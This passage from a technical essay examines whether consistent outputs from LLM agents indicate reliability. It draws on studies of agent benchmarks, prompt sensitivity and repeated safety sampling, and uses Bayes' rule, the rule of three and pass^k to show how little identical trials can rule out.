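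Whether the confound matters depends on how a developer uses the result. A developer deciding which answers to send to a human can use consistency even if it only reflects difficulty, since they usually don't know in advance which questions are hard. But a developer who makes an agent more consistent, for example by lowering the temperature, shouldn't expect it to become more accurate as a result, because the questions are just as hard as before.

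On hard questions the gap reversed for three models, which would mean that consistent answers were less likely to be right. Part of this came from the scoring rule, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference text or the reference text contained it, so "Pasek and Paul" failed against "Pasek & Paul". A model that gives a right answer in the same mismatched wording every time will be marked wrong every time. When Mehta rescored the hard questions by word overlap, consistent tasks scored 9 to 16 points higher than inconsistent ones for all four models.

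Even so, consistent answers to hard questions were mostly wrong. There were 61 combinations of model and hard question with consistent behaviour, and the original rule marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form, which leaves about 36 of 61, or 60%, that were really wrong. (One person made these judgements, so the exact share is uncertain.)

Consistency also worked as a filter. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, but they were right on 87% to 88% of those, 6 to 14 points better than a single run. For Gemini, the filter raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, although Gemini had the largest gap between consistent and inconsistent actions. Agreement on answers and agreement on actions can therefore differ as signals of correctness.

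Taking the majority answer of three runs, by contrast, gained at most two points for any model. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that commit the agent to a wrong path, so many errors recur across runs and voting can't remove them. On 100 of the questions, the models' stated confidence was worse at detecting failures than consistency across runs, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 compared with 0.65 to 0.74.

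A smaller study supports the same conclusion. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The runs were at temperature 1.0 and produced 1,140 traces, or records of a run. The study measured consistency by how similar the sequences of tools were. For two runs, it counted the tools that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches the email, looks up the sender and creates the meeting, and another skips the lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

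When the average similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The arguments the agents passed to the tools, such as search terms, also varied, but this variation was not significantly linked to correctness. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. A tester who compared only text would have judged almost every agent unreliable and missed the one kind of variation that was linked to failure.

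The measures of consistency and correctness overlap, however, because a run had to call every tool the task required to count as correct. An agent that skips a required tool in half its runs therefore scores lower on both measures. This overlap probably makes the link look stronger than it would with an independent check of the results. The result is still informative, because an agent that skips the tool in all ten runs gets a similarity of 1 but no correct runs. Yagubyan also didn't control for difficulty, and vague requests produced less similar sequences than clear ones. The correlation between similarity and correctness was 0.32, so similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

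### How far agreement shifts the odds

Both studies support the claim that consistency raises the probability of a correct answer. The inference from zero variance to reliability needs the stronger claim that consistency establishes correctness. Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two claims are:

P(right | agree) / P(wrong | agree) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong)].

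The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. If agreement is equally common among right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the developer learns nothing from agreement. Mehta's counts are detailed enough to calculate the ratio. In the table, "agree" means that ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, and "right" means that the most common answer was right.

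| Model | Right before looking at agreement | Agree when right | Agree when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Right given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 81% | 61% | 1.3 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 80.5% | 76% | 46% | 1.7 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7% | 73% | 32% | 2.3 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.0% | 32% | 25% | 1.3 | 82% |

Claude usually gets these questions right, so the odds of a right answer before looking at the runs are already 83.5 to 16.5, or about 5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.3 gives about 6.7 to 1, or 87%. Ten nearly identical runs therefore raise the probability of a right answer by less than four points.

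The same ratio gives a very different result on harder questions. If a model is right on 20% of them, the odds of a correct answer start at 1 to 4, and a ratio of 1.3 raises them to about 1 to 3. The agent would be just as consistent, but its answer would still be wrong about three times out of four.

Mehta reports that 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, against 25% of Llama's (the "agree when wrong" column), although Claude was the more accurate model. Claude's errors were more often consistent because its answers were more often consistent overall, on 78% of tasks against Llama's 31%. Among consistent tasks, Claude was wrong on 13% and Llama on 18%. A consistent answer from Claude was therefore a little more trustworthy than one from Llama, but disagreement between runs exposed a smaller share of Claude's errors.

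The likelihood ratio also depends on the test settings. With a reused seed or ideal greedy decoding, trials agree whether the answer is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. Mehta tested the effect of temperature on 20 questions, with five runs each. At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini repeated the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question, and were right 85% and 75% of the time, respectively. At 0.7, they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 different sequences per question. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed this variation but left accuracy unchanged.

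In the main experiment, Gemini's runs at first matched more than 99% of the time, even at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta traced this to a service that didn't fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1. Without a correction for this, Gemini would have looked like the most consistent of the four models while having the lowest accuracy.

More trials can strengthen the evidence only up to a limit. Suppose a model always gives the right answer on a share a of the inputs, always gives the same wrong answer on a share b, and varies on the rest. As the number of trials grows, the inputs on which it varies stop producing unanimous answers, and the probability that a unanimous answer is right approaches a/(a + b). If a is 0.70 and b is 0.08, the limit is about 90%. In Mehta's data, GPT-5 was right on 88.1% of questions when three runs agreed and on 90.2% when five did. To know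 the limit, a developer has to know b, which requires checking some of the unanimous answers against the truth.

### Agents and models that fail the same way each time

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear example of stable failure. The benchmark tests whether agents can do office work in real business software through a web browser. In one task, the agent has to approve an expense claim, enter the bill and its payment in an accounting program, and record the finished job in a customer database. The score is the weighted share of checks that the final state passes. Three models attempted the task three times, and the software started from the same state in every run.

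| Model | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean squared distance from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Ranking these agents by consistency puts the worst first and the best last. Doubao has zero score variance and the largest error, all of it bias. Qwen varies most and comes closest to finishing the task, although none of its runs finished it. Qwen would be the best choice for a company that had to use one of the three for this task and could check the result, because it could repeat a failed run from the starting state.

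Shi and colleagues suggest that Doubao fails deterministically here, which may be right, but three runs are weak evidence. Gemini also scored 0.10 in its first two runs, and a tester who stopped there would have drawn the same conclusion about it. The equal scores also don't show that Doubao made the same mistake each time.

A high average score can also include questions that a model gets wrong on every run. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three models 993 practice questions about Scrum, a set of rules for organising software teams' work. Each model answered all the questions five times with each of three prompts. Average accuracy ranged from about 90% to 97%, above the exam's pass mark of 85%. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.10 to 0.58 percentage points.

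Probably few answers changed between runs here, although Pinhanez and colleagues found that many can change while the total stays stable. If a model had the same 90% chance of success on every question in every run, its total would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. DeepSeek Chat 3.2 was right about 90% of the time, but its total varied by only 0.17 to 0.34 points. Such a small spread is possible only if the model nearly always gets most questions right and certain others wrong.

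Some of those errors were concentrated in particular topics. In a balanced sample with eight questions on each of 13 topics, all three models were perfect or nearly perfect on six topics. Eight questions are too few for a precise estimate, but all three models scored between 50% and 62% on "Stakeholders & Customers" under every prompt.

All three models got some questions wrong under all three prompts. One question was whether the Product Owner, the person who decides what the team should build next, is "the main person responsible for engaging the stakeholders". The models answered "true", but the answer key has "false" because the official Scrum guide gives this responsibility to the whole team. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models learned the common view from years of blogs and courses, and that this outweighed the official text even when the prompt told them to rely on it. Comparing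 different models would not have exposed this error, because models can learn the same popular misconception. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found therefore can't be taken for granted.

At least one of the shared errors came from the test rather than the models. Asked where a team records its most important improvements after a review meeting, all three models chose the plan for the next work period. The answer key gave the general list of future work, but the official guide also mentions the plan for the next period. A consistent mismatch with a reference answer can therefore mean that the reference is wrong or the question is ambiguous, and only a person who reads the case can tell.

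Vilar and colleagues warn against treating low variability as correctness. Their results hardly changed between runs, which is good evidence for their conclusion that the weak topics were real weaknesses rather than bad luck in one run.

Total failure complicates studies that compare consistency. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave more alike from run to run and measured the result with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They ran each task eight times and compared models only on tasks where every model in the group had an average score above zero.

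They give two reasons for dropping the other tasks. First, an agent that scores 0 in all eight runs has a coefficient of 0/0, which is undefined. Second, if those tasks were kept, an agent that always outputs something trivial would look more consistent than one that attempts the work and sometimes succeeds. Drammeh's simulated manual condition, which output nothing, is an extreme case of the second problem.

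One of their results shows why the standard deviation alone would mislead. On one task, average progress fell from 0.375 before training to 0.125 after it, which would be consistent with three successes in eight runs and then one in eight. Because the agent failed more often, the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, making the agent more consistent by that measure. The coefficient of variation rose from 1.4 to 2.8, indicating a deterioration. With one more failure, the standard deviation would have been 0 and the task would have dropped out of the comparison.

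An agent rewarded only for agreeing with itself could earn the maximum reward by always failing in the same way. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it didn't happen in their experiments because the training data came from agents that could already do part of the work. Average progress rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, so greater consistency and better results can go together. But the averages cover only tasks that every model in the comparison could at least partly do. Working out how often these agents fail completely would also require the number of tasks the researchers left out.

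## What a given number of identical trials can rule out

Ten identical trials are good evidence that a system doesn't go wrong half the time, but almost no evidence that it doesn't go wrong once in a hundred runs. Inferring reliability from stable outputs therefore needs a fourth premise, that there were enough trials. The number a given claim requires can be calculated with simple probability.

### How often a varying system agrees with itself

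Suppose each trial on an input has two possible outcomes, such as pass and fail, and the more common one has probability p. (This p describes one input, whereas the p in the definition of reliability was an average over all demands.) If the trials are independent, all n of them have the common outcome with probability p^n and the rare one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that all n agree is the sum:

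p^n + (1 − p)^n.

If a system gives the right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the probability that five independent trials all agree is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. Most five-trial tests of this system will therefore show no variance, even though it fails one time in ten.

| Probability of the common outcome | 3 trials agree | 5 trials agree | 10 trials agree | 116 trials agree |
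|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0.7 | 37% | 17% | 3% | almost never |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 0.0005% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% | 89% |

Even three tosses of a fair coin will all match a quarter of the time. With more than two possible outcomes, the chance that n trials all agree is the sum of the nth powers of the outcomes' probabilities.

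### The highest deviation rate that fits a clean test

In practice the developer doesn't know p and has to work backwards from the trials. Let d be the probability that a trial deviates from the expected outcome. A test of n independent trials has no deviations with probability (1 − d)^n, which shrinks as d grows. By the usual convention, a clean test rules out every d that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − d)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains:

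d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten trials the limit is 26%. A deviation rate of 20% is still possible, since it would produce no deviations in ten trials 11% of the time.

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − d) is close to −d for small d. This is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. The last column of the table applies each limit to 1,200 incidents a year, the workload Drammeh used to estimate savings.

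| Clean trials | Highest remaining deviation rate | Rule of three | Deviations in 1,200 incidents at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | about 540 |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | about 310 |
| 116 | 2.5% | 2.6% | about 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | about 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 |

These rates are upper limits, not estimates, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular system's deviation rate is below it. The difference hardly matters here, because someone who considers every deviation rate equally likely before the test gets almost the same limits from Bayes' rule.

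The formula also assumes that the tester named the expected outcome in advance. If the tester uses the first trial's output as the expected outcome, that trial can't deviate, and only the other n − 1 count. Five matching trials then can't rule out outputs as random as a coin toss, because five tosses of a fair coin all match 6% of the time.

One deviation raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To show that deviations happen less than once in a thousand runs, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials if none deviates, or about 4,700 if one does.

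### Trials that repeat the same draw

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent. If the software resets the seed before each trial and nothing else varies, 116 trials count as one, and the limit is 95% instead of 2.5%. The outputs alone don't show whether this happened, because 116 copies of one draw look the same as 116 independent draws that agree.

Weaker dependence between trials also reduces what they can rule out. Trials on one running server share the kernels it selected at startup, so together they count as one trial of anything that changes only with a restart. Broadwater (2026) warns in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that such shared conditions can correlate repeated outputs and make the calculated uncertainty too small.

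Counting distinct outputs is a simple way to look for copies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater's shorter paper on the same tests, reports exactly 100 unique samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. If "unique" refers to the text, this rules out copies. But the tests included temperature zero, where 100 different texts for every prompt would be surprising, so the count may only be of separate records.

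### The 116 trials and the run left out

If Drammeh's 116 trials were independent, they rule out a deviation rate above 2.5% for the score on that one simulated outage. The score could still deviate about 30 times in 1,200 repetitions. To show a deviation rate of at most one in 1,200, Drammeh would have needed about 3,600 trials without a deviation.

The trials also don't show that the chain is steadier than the single call. About two of the 115 single-call trials deviated from the usual score, and none of the 116 chained trials did. If both conditions had the same deviation rate, there would be a 25% chance that two deviations both fell among the single-call trials (115/231 × 114/230). The difference between the "inconsistent" system and the "deterministic" one could easily be due to chance.

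The single-call run that Drammeh left out lasted 4,009 seconds (67 minutes), and Drammeh suspected a deadlock, in which a program waits for something that never happens. Drammeh discloses the exclusion, and leaving the run out makes sense for comparing typical speeds, since including it would raise the single call's mean time from 42 to 76 seconds. But for a claim about reliability, a run that keeps an engineer waiting for over an hour during an outage is one of the most important results.

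None of the chained trials hung, but this doesn't support the claim that the chain tolerates faults better. If both conditions hang once in 116 trials on average, the chance of seeing no hang in 116 chained trials is (115/116)^116, or about 0.37. The chain makes three calls per trial and so had more chances to hang, but a single hang striking at random among all 464 calls would still fall in the single-call condition a quarter of the time.

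Fault tolerance also includes recovery, which testers can observe only when a fault occurs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends causing failures on purpose to test recovery. For this system, a tester could stop the model halfway through the second call and see whether the engineer still gets a usable brief.

### Steady averages over unsteady tasks

Many reports of stability concern a benchmark average, which can stay steady while individual answers flip, as in the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues. If a benchmark has N tasks, task i succeeds with probability q_i, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the average score from run to run is

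√(Σ q_i(1 − q_i)) / N.

With 100 tasks that each succeed half the time, this is 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 such tasks it is half a point.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for coding assistants with 16 scenarios. Each scenario has one version with a relaxed simulated user and one with an impolite user, which makes 32 test points. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1's quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But on formal checks, such as whether the project's tests pass, only 15 points passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

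The index hides this because it averages twice. It first averages the results for individual points into an overall pass rate, which those results imply should vary by about 6 percentage points from run to run. It then averages the pass rate with five scores from a judge model, which reduces the effect of that variation to about one point.

The unstable points make up half the benchmark, though Podivilov and colleagues describe them as a small set. Some of the 15 points that always passed may be unstable too, since a point with a 90% success rate passes all five runs 59% of the time. The steady index is still useful for its main purpose, detecting when a new version of an assistant gets worse, but it is a poor guide for a user who needs one particular task to work.

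*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) reports even more variation in individual tasks. Its agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions on water chemistry by writing input for a simulator, running it and reading the results. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the agent. GPT-5.1 scored 54.0% in the original run and 49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0% in three reruns. The standard deviation of the reruns was 4.1 points. GPT-5.1 got 42 questions right in all four runs and 40 wrong in all four. The remaining 118 questions, or 59%, switched between right and wrong.

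If each question has its own fixed chance of success, that much switching would give the average a standard deviation of only about 2.8 points. Switching was more common when the simulator's output was long. It affected 47% of questions with outputs of at most 10,000 characters and 74% of those with outputs of 20,000 to 50,000 characters, where the agent had to find the right passage.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate. Jarmak cites a recommendation to use at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation.

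Averages can hide variation in graded scores as well as pass-or-fail ones. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours per task to speed up 32 scientific programs. An agent's score on a task is the percentage of running time it saves, or zero if the program's output becomes incorrect. In the benchmark's first version, eight agents attempted every task three times. Their average scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, while an agent's score on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between attempts. This difference roughly fits the √32 (about 5.7) factor by which averaging 32 independent tasks should reduce the spread.

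Liu and colleagues also measured how much variation came from the scoring. For a later version of the benchmark, they took 173 finished programs by two agents and ran the same verifier on each one twice more. The programs were unchanged, but the average score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Ten programs were scored correct in one run and incorrect in the other. In seven of these cases, the numerical error was within the permitted tolerance once and outside it once, and on many tasks the verifier draws new test inputs each time. A tester therefore can't assume from varying scores that the agent's work varied.

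### 60,000 agent runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured variation between runs on a much larger scale. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Each model ran with two scaffolds (the software that lets it use tools) and at two temperatures, one of them zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 agent runs.

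The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the combination. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. By the formula above, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to an average q(1 − q) of about 0.11. The variation would be the same if 45% of the tasks each had a 50% chance of being solved and the outcomes of the rest were certain.

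Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems at temperature zero, depending on the run. Temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs but didn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in a run of thousands of tokens.

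A small difference in wording can change whether a run succeeds. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Such variation can create false differences between systems. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. In a single run, one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely because of one task. With three runs per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak adds that the closely matching scores in the repeated runs show only that the scorer is stable, not that the agent is deterministic.

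### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A user who needs a task to work every time can learn more from pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts succeed, which is q^k if each attempt succeeds with probability q. A benchmark reports the average of q^k over its tasks.

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of tasks on average. The first always solves the same 80% and never solves the rest, while the second has an 80% chance on every task. The first agent's pass^5 is 80%, and the second's is 0.8^5, or 33%. A single run of each would most likely give similar scores.

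If an agent succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but that method gives too high a value on average, because the power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones.

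In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems per attempt with one scaffold. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the problems every time (pass^5), 37.4% some of the time, and 47.1% never. If every problem had had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, pass^5 would have been only 0.5%.

That 0.5% is roughly the chance that the agent solves five different problems in a row, each chosen at random from the benchmark. This is R(5) in the definition of reliability, and it can be far below pass^5, which measures success on repeated attempts at the same problem.

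An agent that fails identically every time has low variance, but its pass^k is zero because pass^k requires every trial to succeed. A high pass^k for small k still can't replace a larger test, because it is compatible with occasional failures. An agent that succeeds on a task 99% of the time has a pass^5 of about 95%.

Jarmak suggests choosing the measure that matches the deployment. The chance of at least one success is more relevant if a developer can test each patch automatically and keep the first one that works, but every attempt matters if an agent issues refunds that nobody checks.

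### Three samples or a hundred

Broadwater tested how much a safety evaluation changes with the number of samples. Four models each responded to about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark covering many categories of risk. At temperature zero, each model responded to every prompt three times, as is typical in safety benchmarks, and 100 times in a separate test. A judge model labelled the responses. In the 100-sample test, any response that was not both safe and coherent counted as a failure. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures in 100 samples than in three.

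A prompt with a 1% failure rate will show no failures 97% of the time in three samples, but only 37% of the time in 100. Broadwater's shorter paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, concludes that testing with few samples substantially underestimates risk. This is true of individual prompts that show no failures, but not of the average over all prompts. If failure is defined the same way, the failure rate from 270 responses (three from each of 90 prompts) is unbiased, though less precise than the rate from 9,000 (100 from each). The smaller test mainly loses information about which prompts are risky.

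In a preliminary test on one small model, Gemma 3N, the average failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. We would need the results for each prompt to tell how much the responses varied, because a few prompts that fail every time could produce the same averages as many prompts that fail occasionally.

Broadwater found that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough for failure rates of several percent, but 50 samples without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 5.8%. An estimate can therefore settle at zero even when there is a problem that would affect thousands of users.

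The definition of failure had a large effect on the results. If only harmful responses count, Gemma 3N would fail about 5,400 times in 100,000 requests like those in the test, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B about 1,300 times. If responses that should have been refusals also count, the figures are about 19,500 and 1,700. The broader definition raises the ratio between the models' failure rates from 4 to 11 on the same samples.

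### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Some uses require failure rates far below 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, and estimating such a rate precisely takes more. If f is the failure rate, the standard error of an estimate from n trials is √(f(1 − f)/n). To measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million, a tester needs about 10 million trials.

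In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a way to use fewer trials. They turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version several times, and each model's majority answer counted as its answer. The models rarely failed, but their failures clustered on certain inputs. On one template, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures came on versions where a particular fraction was 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came on versions where an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

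The method, called the cross-entropy method, uses this clustering to look for failures where they are most common:

1. Draw a sample of versions, with every version equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Give more probability to names and numbers that appear often among the failures.
3. Draw again from the new distribution, and repeat the adjustment several times.
4. Draw a final sample and weight each failure by its original probability divided by its new probability.

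The weights in the last step correct for the deliberate search. If the new distribution produces a version ten times as often as the original does, a failure on that version counts as a tenth of a failure. Kim and colleagues also mix in some of the original distribution so that no version becomes impossible and no weight becomes extremely large.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. On another template, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer. It also distinguished between models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one template, GPT-OSS-20B failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

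The method requires inputs that fit a template and have known answers, which are easier to get for arithmetic than for customer emails. It also has to find some failures first, because the distribution stays the same after a round that finds none. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method also calculates the failure rate as if every version were equally common, which is unlikely in actual use.

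The clustering matters more for repeated trials than the savings do. A developer who tests the template with the fraction 1/3 could run 3,000 clean trials without seeing the failures at 2/7. Taking the majority vote over more answers made the clustering stronger, because voting removes only the random errors.

### When a few trials are enough

Two trials with different outputs show that a system isn't deterministic. A few trials can also expose common failures. If a system fails 30% of the time, nine trials have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Developers can save effort by planning a large test and stopping at the first deviation. If the system deviates 10% of the time, a 300-trial test would end after about ten trials on average, and it is likely to run in full only if deviations are rare.

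Few runs are also enough to detect large differences between systems. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference, the number of runs that each system needs is roughly

n = 15.7 (σ/δ)².

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For σ = 1.5 points, the typical value in their data, each system needs 36 runs to detect a one-point difference, 9 for two points and only one for ten points. Each run covers all 500 tasks.

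The number of trials needed also depends on how much harm a deviation does. If one bad output in four is acceptable, about ten clean trials on representative inputs are enough.

The cost of tokens often limits the number of trials. Each sample in Broadwater's tests used about 1,800 tokens, including the judge's, so 3,000 samples would use about 5.4 million. The agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged about 426,000 tokens each, so 3,000 runs would use about 1.3 billion. A developer who can run only a fixed number of trials and wants to know the failure rate in actual use usually learns more from testing new inputs than from repeating old ones, because results often vary more between inputs than between repeated trials of the same input.

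Knowing how the software works can replace most repeated trials, as it does for the program that always prints "investigate recent changes". For a model with greedy decoding and batch-invariant software, a few trials under different loads can confirm that the deterministic mode is on. After that, the software's design is a better reason to expect identical outputs than a hundred more trials would be.

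## How changes of wording alter a stable answer

The fifth premise of the inference is that the test inputs and conditions represent those of real use. But users rarely word the same request identically, and software that guarantees identical outputs does so only for identical inputs. A standard formula shows what a developer misses about the effect of wording by repeating a single prompt.

### Variance within a wording and between wordings

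Let s be the score of one trial, and let w be the wording of the prompt, drawn at random from the wordings that users might choose. The law of total variance is

Var(s) = E[Var(s | w)] + Var(E[s | w]).

E[Var(s | w)] is the variance between trials of the same wording, averaged over all wordings. Var(E[s | w]) is the variance between the wordings' average scores. Repeating one prompt estimates Var(s | w) only for that wording and doesn't measure differences between wordings.

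Suppose customers ask a shop's AI assistant whether they can return an opened product, and the right answer is yes. A developer runs each of four wordings of the question ten times.

| Wording | Right answers in ten trials | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return a product that I have opened? | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| I opened the product. Can I still send it back? | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Do you take back opened products? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
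| Is an opened product returnable? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average variance within a wording is 0, but the variance between the wordings' mean scores is 0.25, the largest possible for scores from 0 to 1. A developer who tested only the top wording would see ten right answers and report zero variance. Testing only the bottom wording would also give zero variance, but all ten answers would be wrong. If customers use the four wordings equally often, half of them get a wrong answer.

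The total variance would also be 0.25 if the assistant answered every wording correctly half the time. But then all of the variance would come from differences between trials of the same wording, and ten trials of any one wording would almost certainly include both correct and incorrect answers.

### What testers change

Prompt sensitivity is a change in output or accuracy when the wording or format of the input changes but its meaning does not. Testers may paraphrase an instruction, change its separators, spacing or capitalization, or reorder the options in a multiple-choice test. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) also lists the choice and order of worked examples among the known causes.

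Testers can also change a detail of the task itself, such as a number, to see whether stable success on one input extends to similar inputs. This doesn't test prompt sensitivity, because the right answer may change too.

Early results, from models that are now old, include some extreme cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues, first released in 2023, that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

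### Ten prompts, five seeds

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, compared the effects of wording and random sampling on nine open models, using three sets of questions. In one test, each model answered every question under ten prompts. In another, the prompt stayed the same and each model answered with five seeds at temperature 0.7. For multiple-choice questions, they also changed the order of the options.

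Changing the prompt could change the answer to a simple question. Asked whose portrait was on the $500 bill, Llama-3.1 70B correctly chose William McKinley under one prompt but chose Benjamin Franklin under another.

The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. One of the ten prompts lowered accuracy sharply for every model, so the last column leaves it out.

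| Model | Five seeds | Order of options | Ten prompts | Nine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.6–67.1% | 63.7–69.9% | 54.8–68.3% | 63.6–68.3% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 65.3–66.0% | 65.0–69.1% | 49.9–68.5% | 59.2–68.5% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 51.4–51.9% | 49.2–55.6% | 42.4–51.9% | 47.6–51.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.4–44.9% | 38.5–52.2% | 34.6–44.8% | 37.8–44.8% |

Accuracy varied by at most 1.5 points between seeds, but by 4 to 14 points when the prompt or the order of options changed, even without the outlier. In their summary, Nalbandyan and colleagues report shifts of up to 10% from paraphrasing on MMLU-Pro and up to 6.1% from changing the option order on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. Their detailed results include larger shifts, such as 7.6 points from option order for Qwen2 7B on AGIEval.

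Qwen2 7B would have looked like the most dependable of the nine models in a test that only repeated the same prompts. On MMLU-Pro, 92.5% of its pairs of answers agreed when only the seed changed, compared with 83.3% for the much larger Llama-3.1 405B. When the prompt's wording changed, Qwen's agreement dropped to 49.1%, while Llama's fell only to 79.8%.

Two features of the design probably widen the ranges. Some of the ten prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, while the outlier asks for a single letter, so the prompts differ in how much reasoning they allow as well as in wording. The researchers also put the right answer in the same position for every question when they reordered the options. If a model tends to choose option A, its accuracy rises across all the questions when A is always right. Shuffling the options separately for each question would mostly cancel this effect in the average,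 although the order could still affect the answer to a particular question.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, on existing benchmark questions changed in several ways. A judge model classified 99.8% of the changed questions as keeping all the crucial information, and experts checked a sample of the riskiest changes.

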